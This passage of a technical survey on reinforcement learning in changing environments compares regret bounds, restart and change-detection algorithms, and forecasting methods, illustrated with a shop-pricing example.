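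At δ = 0.00001, the loss is about 0.0215 per step, whether the run lasts a million steps or a billion. To halve it, the environment would have to change eight times more slowly.

Krishnamurthy and Gopalan (2021), in *On Slowly-varying Non-stationary Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can avoid a loss of order δ^(1/3) T in the worst case, even when the change at each step is limited. Limiting each step rules out sudden jumps, but it does not make the worst case easier than limiting only the total change, because the lower bound is of the same order.

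A theorem that guarantees sublinear regret therefore assumes that longer runs have slower drift. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) makes this explicit by defining a slowly varying environment as one that changes by at most order T^(−κ) per step, for some positive κ. For drift of T^(−d) per step, *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives regret of order T^(1−d/3), which is sublinear only if d is positive. This scaling is a reasonable way to compare a family of problems, but an agent in one particular environment cannot slow the drift by running longer, so for that agent the loss per step is more informative than the exponent of T.

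Random drift has the same effect. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Auto-Regressive Temporal Dependency* (2022) studies average rewards that change randomly within fixed limits. Sometimes the two best actions have average rewards so close that the next random step can reverse their ranking. Even an agent with all past information then picks the worse one with a constant probability, so its average loss never falls to zero.

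The loss in the worst case can be far greater than the loss in a particular environment. In the shop, average takings at €6 fall by €240 over the year, so δ is about 0.0018 per day as a fraction of the highest average, €360. If the shop ignored its shelf and treated the three prices as a bandit, δ^(1/3) would suggest a loss of about €44 a day. Yet a shop that always charged €5 would lose at most €10 on an average full-shelf day. The general rate is higher because it has to cover environments that change direction unpredictably and keep reversing the order of the actions, which doesn't happen when taste falls in a straight line.

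Krishnamurthy and Gopalan's algorithm has a lower regret bound when the gap between the two actions' average rewards is large. It alternates between the actions until one is clearly better, then ignores the other until it could have caught up. If the gap is 0.2 and each average can move by up to 0.00001 per step, closing the gap takes at least 10,000 steps, and the agent doesn't need to explore during that time. If the gap stays constant and drift is slow enough (a total change of roughly 0.004 over a million steps, ignoring constants), the bound grows only logarithmically with T, as in a stationary bandit.

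Smooth change also helps. *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2024) traces the δ^(1/3) T guarantee to 2014 work by Slivkins, which treated the current time as an observed feature and assumed that nearby times have similar rewards. The agent can then learn from neighbouring dates, even though no date repeats. Later work obtained better rates for smoother curves. If average rewards follow a twice-differentiable curve of fixed shape, stretched over the length of the run, the exponent of T in the bound on lost reward falls from 2/3 to 3/5.

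### A benchmark for changing MDPs

In an MDP, the best action for the present step depends on what happens afterwards, so the bandit definition does not carry over directly. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, use the frozen environment at each step as the benchmark. Let ρ*_t be the highest long-run average reward that any policy could earn if the environment stopped changing at step t. Dynamic regret is then

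Σ_t [ ρ*_t − expected reward at step t ]

Rewards and transitions have separate budgets. B_r is the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any average reward. B_p is the same sum for transitions, where the size of a change is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all next states.

In a bandit, an agent that knew every average reward in advance could earn exactly the benchmark. In an MDP it might earn more or less, because a change can find it in a favourable or an unfavourable state. Cheung and colleagues prove that the best possible policy, even one designed with full knowledge of the changes, beats the frozen benchmark by at most

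4(D + 1) √( (B_r + 2D·B_p) T )

where D is the largest diameter of any of the frozen environments. For fixed budgets, this error grows like √T, more slowly than their regret bound. Replacing the true optimum with the frozen benchmark therefore leaves the rate unchanged. The benchmark could also be higher than any policy can earn, but that only makes the measured regret larger, so an upper bound remains valid.

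The error bound can be very loose. Suppose the shop's taste falls from 120 to 80 in one year, rises back to 120 in the next, and continues like this for ten years. With rewards again measured as fractions of €360, B_r is about 6.7, B_p is 8 and D is 2.5 days. The formula gives an error bound of €2.1 million, although even the best policies would bring in only about €760,000 over the ten years.

Apart from a one-off effect of the starting and final stock, a policy can beat the frozen benchmark only by having the right stock when conditions change. In the long-run average calculation, a full shelf is worth €150 more than a low one when taste is 120, and about €29 more when taste is 80. Changes in this advantage can add at most about €120 a year, which is less than 0.2% of takings. The frozen benchmark is therefore a good one for the shop, although the general theorem does not show this.

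### Why the first MDP rate was slower

Cheung and colleagues' algorithm estimates rewards and transitions from a sliding window of W steps. It also considers transition probabilities that lie outside the range the data support, by an extra margin η (a later section explains why). Writing V for B_r + B_p and ignoring the size of the MDP, the main costs are

T/√W + VW/η + Tη

The last two are smallest together at η = √(VW/T), where each is √(VWT). Balancing this against T/√W gives W = √(T/V) and a regret of order

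V^(1/4) T^(3/4)

With T = 1,000,000 and V = 10, the window is about 316 steps and the regret is about 56,000, compared with 21,500 for the bandit. The full bound also grows with the diameter and the numbers of states and actions. With only one state, transitions can't change, so the margin is unnecessary and the rate returns to V^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Regret bounds have a similar exponent in linear bandits, where an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features and the weights drift. Several papers had claimed a bound of T^(2/3), but *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) reports that a correct analysis of their methods gives only T^(3/4), a weaker bound, unless the feature vectors of the available actions are orthogonal.

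A bandit is an MDP with one state, so no algorithm for general MDPs can beat the bandit lower bound of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds that also account for the size of the MDP. For a tabular MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, the bound is of order D^(2/3) (SAV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). The proof again divides the run into blocks, each with a new MDP that is hard to learn. So no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret in an MDP whose total change grows in proportion to T.

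Ortner, Gajane and Auer, in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, use restarts to reach a regret bound of V^(1/3) T^(2/3), measured against the true optimal policy instead of the frozen benchmark. The phases between restarts get longer, so with V = 10 and a million steps there are about 670 phases, and the last takes about 4,500 steps. However, the algorithm must be given the amount of change within each phase, and an agent rarely has such detailed information. The algorithm adds this amount to its margins of error so that the range of environments it considers includes any it might meet in that phase.

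Zhou and colleagues find the same dependence on information in linear MDPs, where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Their restart algorithm achieves regret of order T^(2/3) if it knows the change between each pair of restarts, but a worse T^(3/4) if it knows only the total.

The table shows only how the bounds depend on change, time and the noise level, and it leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. An upper bound is a guarantee for a particular algorithm, and a lower bound applies to every algorithm.

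| Source | Problem | Order of regret | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Besbes and colleagues | Bandit | V^(1/3) T^(2/3), upper and lower | Agent knows V |
| Krishnamurthy and Gopalan | Bandit with two actions | δ^(1/3) T, upper and lower | Averages move by at most δ per step; agent knows δ |
| Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues | Bandit | √(T(S + 1)), upper | Best action changes S times; agent need not know S |
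| Zhang | Bandit | (σ²V)^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √(VT), upper and lower | V ≥ 1; agent knows V and a limit on the noise |
| Cheung and colleagues | MDP | V^(1/4) T^(3/4), upper | Finite diameter; agent knows the total budgets |
| Ortner and colleagues | MDP | V^(1/3) T^(2/3), upper | Finite diameter; agent knows the change in each phase |
| Zhou and colleagues | MDP | V^(1/3) T^(2/3), lower | Holds even if the agent knows V |
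| Zhou and colleagues | Linear MDP with episodes | V^(1/3) T^(2/3) or V^(1/4) T^(3/4), upper | Agent knows the change between restarts, or only the total |
| RestartQ-UCB, as given by Nonaka and colleagues | MDP with episodes | V^(1/3) T^(2/3), upper | Agent knows V and the change between restarts |

Algorithms that don't know the budget are the subject of the next section.

### What better restarts add

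RestartQ-UCB periodically resets every estimate to its highest possible value. Its lost reward grows with V and T at the slowest rate that any algorithm can guarantee. The number of restarts grows like V^(2/3) T^(1/3), so restarts are on the order of (T/V)^(2/3) steps apart.

The partial restarts of Nonaka and colleagues keep this framework but raise the estimates by less. They prove that changes in the environment can move a correct value by at most

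Δ_r + ½ Δ_p × (largest correct value at any later step of the episode)

where Δ_r and Δ_p are the budgets for rewards and transitions. If both budgets are 0.1 and the largest later value is 8, the limit is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. Raising estimates by this amount is enough only if none of them had fallen below the lowest correct value since the previous restart, which Nonaka and colleagues assume.

They also propose selective restarts, which change only the entries for the states and actions that led to the current one. These entries are raised or lowered depending on whether the latest estimate is higher or lower than the one from the previous visit. RestartQ-UCB's guarantee does not automatically carry over, because it relies on entries staying at or above the correct values, and selective restarts can lower them. Nonaka and colleagues report large reductions in regret in simulations, but these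 do not prove a better rate.

Zhou and colleagues also tested restarts in simulation. Their environment had 15 states and 7 actions, and it moved through five MDPs, either jumping to the next one every 100 episodes or changing into it gradually over 100 episodes. In both cases the algorithm earned much more reward with restarts than without them, and the difference was larger when the changes were abrupt. Zhou and colleagues multiplied the exploration bonus by 0.001 because they considered the worst-case analysis too pessimistic. The results therefore support restarting, but they do not test the algorithm with the settings for which the regret bound holds.

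## Can an algorithm cope without knowing how fast the environment changes?

The restart period W = (T/V)^(2/3) from the previous section depends on the variation budget V. An agent rarely knows V, because V depends on how the hidden factor will behave until the end of the run. Suppose T = 1,000,000 and the true budget is 10. The table shows how the budget the agent assumes affects the two parts of the loss, T/√W for relearning and WV for outdated data.

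| Assumed budget | Restart period | Relearning | Outdated data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (64 times too low) | 34,500 | 5,400 | 345,000 | 350,000 |
| 10 (correct) | 2,150 | 21,500 | 21,500 | 43,000 |
| 640 (64 times too high) | 135 | 86,000 | 1,300 | 87,000 |

As with step sizes, overestimating the rate of change is safer than underestimating it, but it makes the agent relearn constantly even when almost nothing is changing. Theorists have therefore looked for "prior-free" algorithms, which don't require the drift rate as an input.

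### Letting a bandit choose the window

Cheung and colleagues handle an unknown rate of change with bandit-over-reinforcement learning (BORL), which divides the run into blocks of about √T steps. For each block, a bandit algorithm picks a window length and the margin η from a short list, and BORL runs their sliding-window algorithm from scratch with those settings. The bandit algorithm treats each combination of settings as an action and the block's total reward as the reward for that action, so it more often picks settings that have produced more reward. It is a relative of Exp3, chosen because the same settings can produce different rewards from block to block as the environment changes.

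With T = 1,000,000, there are about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps. A bandit algorithm that makes one choice per block loses about √1,000 ≈ 32 blocks' worth of reward, or 32,000 steps' worth. In general, this overhead is of order T^(3/4). It is the second term in the regret that Wei and Luo (2021) list for BORL in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, V^(1/4) T^(3/4) + T^(3/4).

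When V is above 1, the overhead is no larger than the other term. But the overhead remains even if the environment never changes, in which case an ordinary learner would lose only about √T = 1,000. Shorter blocks would give the bandit algorithm more choices to learn from, but a window can't be longer than its block, and at V = 1 the best window is already about √T steps long.

### MASTER: copies of a learner on a random schedule

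Wei and Luo's own algorithm, MASTER, can run on top of many existing learners and looks for signs that the environment has changed. Before each round (a step in a bandit, an episode in an MDP), the existing learner, called the base learner, must output an optimistic estimate of the best average reward available. While the environment is nearly stationary, this estimate must be at least about as high as the true best, and the average amount by which the estimates exceed the rewards received must shrink at a known rate, such as 1/√t after t rounds. Algorithms that add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate usually meet these conditions.

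MASTER works in blocks whose lengths are powers of two. It divides each block into slots of every shorter power of two and starts a fresh copy of the base learner in some slots, chosen at random. With a rate of 1/√t, a slot receives a copy with probability √(slot length / block length). For a block of 1,024 rounds, four of the 11 slot lengths look like this:

| Slot length | Slots | Chance of a copy | Expected copies | Smallest change a copy can notice |
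|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | about 0.03 |
| 256 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | about 0.06 |
| 16 | 64 | 1/8 | 8 | about 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 | about 1 |

In each round, the shortest copy scheduled for that round chooses the action and learns from the result, while the others pause. Short copies can detect only large changes, but they start often enough to detect them soon. Because each copy starts afresh, it also explores actions that an older copy has stopped trying.

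The probabilities limit how much these copies lose in total. A copy that runs for 16 rounds loses about √16 = 4, so eight of them lose about 32. Two copies of 256 rounds also lose about 32, as does the single copy of 1,024 rounds. Together, the copies of all 11 lengths lose about 11 × √1,024, or roughly 350.

MASTER restarts everything if either of two tests finds a change:

- **Test 1** runs when a copy finishes. It compares the copy's average reward with the lowest optimistic estimate since the block began. If the reward is well above that estimate, some policy must have become better.
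- **Test 2** runs in every round. It averages the difference between the estimates and the rewards received since the block began. If the rewards fall far short of the estimates, the environment has probably become worse for the current policy.

Wei and Luo prove that the regret is of order

min( √(LT), V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T )

up to logarithmic factors, where L is the number of changes plus one. MASTER needs to know neither L nor V, and no algorithm can improve on this dependence on change and time even if it knows both. With ten changes in a million rounds, √(LT) is about 3,300, while methods with a fixed window or restart period have a bound of order L^(1/3) T^(2/3), or about 22,000.

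The result covers bandits and episodic MDPs. In an MDP that runs without a break, such as the shop, MASTER also needs the largest diameter the environment can have as an input. If that is unknown, Wei and Luo add BORL on top, which brings back the extra T^(3/4) term.

### Why MASTER's tests almost never find a change

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, put numbers into MASTER's formulas. To find a change, the difference measured by each test must exceed a threshold of at least

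Test 1: 54 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √n

Test 2: 18 (log₂ T + 1) ln(T/δ) / √n

where n is the number of rounds averaged and δ, below 1, is the allowed probability of error. Rewards and estimates lie between 0 and 1, so neither difference can exceed 1. In a run of a million rounds, even with n = T and δ close to 1, the thresholds are 15.6 and 5.2.

Gerogiannis and colleagues conclude that the tests cannot work unless the run lasts at least 1.24 billion rounds. A shop that sets one price a day would take over three million years to reach that many. The figure comes from Test 1, and by the same calculation, Test 2 alone could detect a change in runs of about 80 million rounds. Both figures are best cases. With the constants that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two actions, the minimum is 143 billion rounds.

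The regret bound has the same problem. Gerogiannis and colleagues show that it is at least

24 (log₂ T + 1) ln T (1 + 15 ln T) × √T

At T = 1,000,000, the bound is about 1.4 billion, but an agent can lose at most 1 per round, or a million in total. The bound is informative only once √T exceeds the factor multiplying it. At T = 1,000,000, that factor is 1.4 million and √T is only 1,000. The factor grows slowly, and the two become equal at about 20 million, when T is roughly 4 × 10^14, which would take over 12,000 years at a thousand rounds per second.

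This doesn't contradict Wei and Luo's theorem, because a rate leaves out constants and logarithms. In the proof, the factor log₂ T + 1 counts the lengths of copies, and ln(T/δ) keeps false alarms rare across the whole run. The constants build up as the proof combines inequalities. A user could lower the thresholds until the tests worked, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

If MASTER's tests never detect a change, only its random schedule remains, and it behaves much like a learner that restarts at random. Gerogiannis and colleagues confirmed this in simulated bandits with five actions and up to 100,000 steps. MASTER detected no changes, and when the changes were large, its regret was close to that of an algorithm that restarted with probability 0.05 at every step.

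Methods that tested the rewards directly for a shift did much better. When there were ten large changes, they declared between eight and nine on average. But in a harder version, where the worst action became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05, the method with built-in exploration declared only 1.2 of the ten changes on average.

### DARLING: testing for change directly

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) extends direct detection to episodic MDPs. Its algorithm also wraps around a base learner, but at regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which the agent picks a random action whenever it reaches a monitored state. The algorithm uses the results only to look for changes. The base learner doesn't train on them because its guarantee assumes data from its own choices.

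For every monitored state, action and step of the episode, DARLING keeps a list of the rewards and a record of which states followed. After each new entry it applies a standard test, the generalised likelihood ratio test. The test tries every way of splitting a list into an earlier and a later part, and measures how much better two separate averages fit the data than a single one. If the improvement for any split exceeds

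ln(n^(3/2) / δ)

for a list of n entries, DARLING resets the learner and all the lists. The experiments used δ = 1/√T.

Suppose a run has 50,000 episodes and a list contains 100 rewards with an average of 0.5. If the average of new rewards jumps to 0.9, the test detects the change after about 50 more entries. If it rises only to 0.6, the test will probably miss the change however many entries are added, because 100 earlier entries are too few.

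For this reason, the theorem requires change points to be far enough apart for the lists to fill up before and after each change. It also requires random probing to reach every monitored state with at least some fixed probability, because no algorithm can detect a change in something the agent never samples. In a table, probing must reach every state at every step with at least that probability.

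Under these conditions, DARLING's regret is of order √(SAH³NT), up to logarithmic factors, for an environment with S states and A actions that changes N times in T episodes of H steps. MASTER's regret is larger by a factor of H. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret of lower order than √(SAH³NT). Their proof uses environments in which, after a change, the best action may be the one the agent has tried least. For linear MDPs with d features, the upper and lower bounds are both of order d√(H³NT).

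In their experiments, agents had to find the right sequence of actions in two "combination lock" problems over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. DARLING earned the most reward in every setting with abrupt changes. It also did well under drift. In the tabular problem with drift, it beat RestartQ-UCB, which needs to know the budget. Gerogiannis and colleagues note that almost all of these experiments violated the theorem's conditions.

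It is doubtful that detection explains these results. They set the probing frequency from the theorem, which for a table gives one probing episode in every

2√T (ln T)² / √(kSAH)

episodes, where k is the number of restarts so far plus one. With 20 combinations of state and action and five steps per episode, that is one in about 5,200, or nine in the whole run. No list could then have more than nine entries, but the test needs at least 14 even if rewards switch cleanly from 0 to 1. A larger table has more probing episodes but also more lists to fill. When it has more combinations of state and action than steps per episode, the average list gets less than one entry in 50,000 episodes.

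If the experiments followed this formula, DARLING must have rarely restarted, and much of its advantage may come from its base learner. So DARLING, like MASTER, has a nearly optimal rate, but the constants and logarithms in that rate make its detector almost inactive in runs of practical length. Probing more often would fix this in practice but sacrifice more reward.

### How a detector of jumps responds to slow drift

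DARLING's theorem gives no useful guarantee under drift. If the environment changes slightly in every episode, N is about T, and the bound grows at least in proportion to T. The separation condition also fails, because there is no stable period before or after a change.

A jump detector can still work reasonably well when the environment changes slowly. If rewards are 0 or 1 and their average is near one half and moves by v per observation, the best place to split a list of n observations is the middle. The averages of the two halves then differ by vn/2, and splitting improves the fit by roughly n³v²/8. At v = 0.0001 and with the threshold used above, the test detects a change after about 2,400 observations, when the average has moved by 0.24. By comparison, the best restart interval for a plain average is about 940 observations.

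The detector waits about two and a half times too long to restart here, but it doesn't need v as an input. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the interval between its restarts is proportional to v^(−2/3), as the best interval is. This may explain why, as Gerogiannis and colleagues report, methods designed for jumps often do well under drift in bandit experiments.

Sparse probing weakens this advantage. If the detector samples only one step in ten, it needs about 4,900 steps to find the same drift, and by then the average has moved by 0.49.

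### The computation needed after a change

Even an agent that knows exactly what has changed must work out new values. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Peng and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies the smallest possible change to an episodic MDP, in which one action in one state becomes a little more likely to lead to one next state and less likely to lead to another. The task is to keep an up-to-date estimate of the best value obtainable from the starting state.

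They prove that, under an assumption discussed below, no algorithm can do this in much less than S × A × H time per change on average. Solving the whole MDP again takes about that long if each action has only a few possible next states. With a million states, ten actions and 100 steps, that is around a billion operations. The result holds even if the algorithm only has to tell whether the best value is at least H/4 or at most H/100.

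The proof uses the problem of deciding, for n sets B and n sets C built from a small pool of elements, whether any C lies entirely inside some B. Checking every pair takes about n² steps. The problem can be turned into an MDP in which each choice of a B leads to a random element of that set, and an element gives a reward only if it belongs to the current C. If all the B's are the same size, the best value shows whether the current C lies inside one of them. Moving on to the next C takes only a few changes to the MDP, so going through all of them takes little more than n updates. If each update took much less than n steps, this method would take fewer than n² steps in total.

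Peng and Papadimitriou suggest that restarting may therefore be better than updating. This applies to the worst case, and updating worked better in Csáji and Monostori's scheduling experiment. Peng and Papadimitriou also show that when the only change is that a state gains a new action, the time for an update depends on H and the required accuracy but not on the number of states.

They assumed the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH), which concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most k of them. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. SETH states that for any constant c below 1, no algorithm can solve k-SAT in about 2^(cn) steps once k is large enough. Peng and Papadimitriou called the hypothesis widely accepted, but it is unproven.

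In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), and with it SETH, which implies ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a proof formalised in Lean. OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT for every fixed k in time 2^O(n log log n / √log n), according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. A month later, Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

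Peng and Papadimitriou's theorem remains valid, but it no longer rules anything out, because its condition, SETH, fails. This does not prove that fast updates are possible. Fortnow points out that statements derived from SETH may still be true.

A weaker assumption, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, could support part of the result. It holds that, given two lists of n binary vectors, no algorithm can find a pair, one from each list, with no 1 in the same position much faster than by checking all n² pairs. Chukhin (2026) notes in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture is still open. The question about sets is the same problem in another form, since C lies inside B exactly when C shares no element with the complement of B. The simple argument above therefore works under this conjecture, at least for an agent that needs accurate values. The claim about rough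 estimates relies on a further result derived from SETH, so it would need a new proof.

The evidence for the conjecture is mixed. Chukhin proves that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot do much better than checking every pair when the vectors are somewhat longer than the conjecture requires, but ordinary programs are not limited to a fixed number of layers. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refutes another hypothesis that theorists had used to argue that a version of the problem with longer vectors is hard.

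None of this has yet made updates faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

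## Can the agent infer or forecast the hidden factor?

Windows, restarts and change detectors deal with change by discarding old data. An agent can instead keep its data and model the hidden factor, either estimating its present value or predicting its next one. Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that only tracks the present must start learning again even when the environment returns to conditions it has met before. A model can avoid this relearning, but the agent must first learn the model, and the hidden factor must affect something the agent observes.

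### Hidden modes and hidden parameters

A hidden-mode MDP is a switching environment, like those Amiri and Magnússon study, in which the agent neither sees nor influences the current mode. Choi and colleagues give the example of a lift system with a morning rush, an evening rush and quiet periods. The controller can infer the current mode only from passengers' requests.

A hidden-mode MDP is a special case of a POMDP with far fewer probabilities to learn. In a general POMDP with M modes, N states and K actions, every combination of mode and state can have its own probability of leading to every other combination, which makes M²N²K probabilities. A hidden-mode MDP needs only one table of state transitions per mode and one table of switches between modes, which makes N²MK + M².

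Choi and colleagues compared the two models on a problem of controlling traffic lights at a narrowed road. With 8 states, 3 modes and 2 actions, the hidden-mode model has 393 probabilities instead of 1,152. They fitted both models with versions of the Baum-Welch algorithm, which alternates between estimating the hidden modes and re-estimating the model. Over 20 repetitions, the hidden-mode model improved faster as data accumulated and needed much less computing time. The tests measured the accuracy of the model, not the reward an agent could earn with it, and the algorithm needed the number of modes as an input. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) addresses the separate problem of choosing actions.

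A hidden-parameter MDP replaces the modes with one or more unobserved numbers. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) gives the example of terrain friction under a robot. In the original definition, as *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) presents it, the environment draws the parameter at the start of each episode and keeps it fixed throughout. Later versions let it change. In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), it drifts smoothly and may return to earlier values, much like the shop's taste.

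### Updating a belief about taste

A belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of the hidden factor. Suppose taste is either 80 or 120 and switches with probability 0.01 each day. The shop knows this, and knows that expected sales with a full shelf are taste − 10 × price. Actual sales follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ten items, which at a price of €5 is the €50 used earlier. For simplicity, the shop judges taste by full-shelf sales alone.

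Yesterday evening the shop was certain that taste was 80. Because taste may have switched overnight, the chance that it is 120 is now 1%. The shop charges €4, so it expects 40 sales if taste is 80 and 80 sales if taste is 120. It sells 65. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(65 sales | taste 120) / P(65 sales | taste 80)

Sales of 65 are 1.5 standard deviations below 80 and 2.5 above 40. The ratio is therefore e^(−1.5²/2) / e^(−2.5²/2) = e² ≈ 7.4. The odds rise from 1:99 to 7.4:99, so the chance that taste is 120 is now about 7%.

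Before the next day's update, the shop again allows for a switch, which raises the chance from 0.07 to 0.07 × 0.99 + 0.93 × 0.01 ≈ 0.08. If it then sells 70 items at €4 with a full shelf, the ratio is e⁴ ≈ 55 and the chance rises to 82%.

The shop maximises expected takings on a full-shelf day by charging €4 while this chance is below 25%, €5 while it is between 25% and 75%, and €6 while it is above 75%. So €5 can be the best price when the shop is uncertain, even though it is not the best price for either level of taste. After two days of evidence, the shop switches to €6 without having tried it recently. In Q-learning, sales at €4 would have changed only the entry for €4, but a change in belief changes the predictions for all three prices.

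Tomorrow's belief depends only on today's belief, the price and the sales, so the shelf and the belief together form the state of an ordinary MDP. The best policy for this MDP is also the best policy for the original problem. But the MDP quickly becomes too large to solve exactly as the number of hidden values grows.

### Some policies reveal more than others

How quickly the agent notices a change depends on what it observes and what it does. Banerjee, Liu and How (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes*, study an environment that switches once, at an unknown time, between two known MDPs. If the detector may raise a false alarm with a small probability ζ, its average delay is roughly

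|ln ζ| / (I + d)

where I is the average logarithm of the probability ratio per observation after the change, and d is a small term for the prior chance of a switch. For the shop's sales, I is 8, so one full-shelf day is usually enough. Suppose the shop instead recorded only whether the shelf was low the next morning. At €4 the chance of a low shelf is 80% if taste is 120 and 40% if it is 80, so I is only about 0.33. With ζ = 0.01, the delay is then about 13 full-shelf days.

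The policy also affects I. A low shelf holds 20 items that sell at any price, so low-shelf days provide no evidence about taste. Higher prices leave the shelf full more often and so produce more evidence. Banerjee and colleagues show that an agent can lose a lot of reward if it follows the best policy for the environment it believes it is in until a detector signals a change, because that policy may produce little evidence of the change. Their strategy uses two thresholds to balance detection against reward, and it did better than standard detectors in a simulated task.

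### Forecasting how well a policy will do

An agent can also forecast rewards without modelling the hidden factor. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) present a method called Prognosticator. It estimates how well a policy would have done in each past episode, fits a curve to those estimates and extends it into the future. It then adjusts the policy to improve its forecast performance.

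Suppose taste falls from 110 to 90 in steps of 5 over five periods, and the shop has a good estimate of full-shelf takings at each price in each period:

| Price | Takings in the five periods | Average | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 | €280, €260, €240, €220, €200 | €240 | €180 |
| €5 | €300, €275, €250, €225, €200 | €250 | €175 |
| €6 | €300, €270, €240, €210, €180 | €240 | €150 |

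€5 has the higher average, and in the latest period €4 and €5 are tied. €4 has the higher forecast, and it is the best price for the next day's takings if taste falls to 85. Fitting a straight line to five points gives them weights of −0.4, −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 in the forecast, from oldest to newest. Because the oldest two weights are negative, high takings in those periods lower a price's forecast, as they imply a steeper decline since.

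Extrapolation removes the lag but amplifies noise. With k observations, the forecast's variance is about 4/k times that of a single observation, compared with 1/k for a plain average. In the earlier example, where the target rises by 0.001 per observation and the noise is 1, the best constant step size leaves a mean squared error of 0.012 however long the run. A fitted line has a lower error after about 330 observations and keeps improving. But if the target follows a random walk, there is no trend to extrapolate, and even with the best k, the line's error is about 46% larger than that of the best constant step size.

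Prognosticator has another source of noise, because the agent never ran most of the policies it evaluates. The method weights past rewards by the probability that the new policy would take the same actions, divided by the probability under the old policy. If the old policy chose €4 with probability 0.1 and the new one would choose it with probability 0.5, a day at €4 counts five times. These ratios multiply over an episode, and ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024, so a few episodes can dominate the estimate. One version of the method uses these weights when fitting the curve, which reduces the noise but introduces some bias.

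Chandak and colleagues tested both versions of Prognosticator in simulations of diabetes treatment, product recommendation and reaching a moving goal. They compared them with one method that learned only from the newest data and another that weighted all past data equally. In the recommendation and goal tasks, both versions had lower regret than either alternative when the environment changed. In the diabetes task, only the version with the weighted fit did well. Each result comes from the best of about 2,000 combinations of settings, and such extensive tuning would be hard in a live system. Prognosticator was particularly sensitive to the setting that keeps its policy random. It assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent does not influence the change.

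### Using the calendar

*Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (Shimizu, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses recurring conditions, such as seasons, to predict future rewards in contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information before each choice. The method reweights past data that share a feature with the future date, such as the day of the week, and uses a regression model for the remaining change.

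The choice of feature involves a trade-off. For example, matching by month instead of season makes the old data more relevant but leaves less of it. In simulations, the method was more accurate than Prognosticator when the calendar explained much of the variation in rewards, and about as accurate when it explained little.

They also tested it on logs from the video app Kuaishou, training on one month and estimating rewards in the next. The reward was the share of a video's length that a user watched. Over ten runs, the new method scored 1.67 on average (standard deviation 0.63), compared with 1.39 (0.59) for Prognosticator and 1.48 (0.31) for a simpler regression method. This is weak evidence of an advantage, because the differences are about one standard error or less if the runs were independent.

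### Learning the hidden variable with neural networks

When the agent has no list of modes, it can learn its own summary of the hidden factor. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, assume that the hidden parameters stay fixed within an episode and change between episodes according to a fixed rule. Their method, LILAC, has three main parts:

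- One network compresses a finished episode into a few numbers z, which must contain enough information for another network to reproduce the episode's transitions and rewards.
- A network with a memory predicts the next episode's z from earlier ones.
- The policy receives the predicted z along with the state.

Because the policy takes z as an input, it can change its behaviour as soon as the prediction changes. Prognosticator has to retrain its policy, so Xie and colleagues expect it to lag when the environment changes quickly.

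LILAC earned more reward than three standard methods on all four test tasks: a robot arm with a moving target, a running robot with changing wind and target speeds, a walking robot with a changing load, and a navigation task. Each method was run three times per task. Soft actor-critic, which pooled data from all episodes, settled on an average behaviour. LILAC's performance on the arm task hardly changed as the target's speed varied from 0.2 to 0.8 radians per episode.

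That result has limited generality because the target moved around a circle by the same angle every time. Its next position was almost perfectly predictable at any speed, and it kept returning to the same region. The experiment shows that fast change need not hurt an agent that can predict it, but it does not test drift that changes direction unpredictably. LILAC also keeps its prediction for the whole episode, even if the first few steps show it is wrong.

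A more recent method, FORL, combines a forecast with evidence from the current episode. Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, study agents whose position readings are off by an unknown amount that changes between episodes. A forecasting model uses past offsets to predict the current one. A second model uses the agent's movements to work out where it could be. For example, if the agent moves north three steps and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. FORL picks the forecast that best agrees with these possible positions.

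| Task | No correction | Forecast only | FORL |
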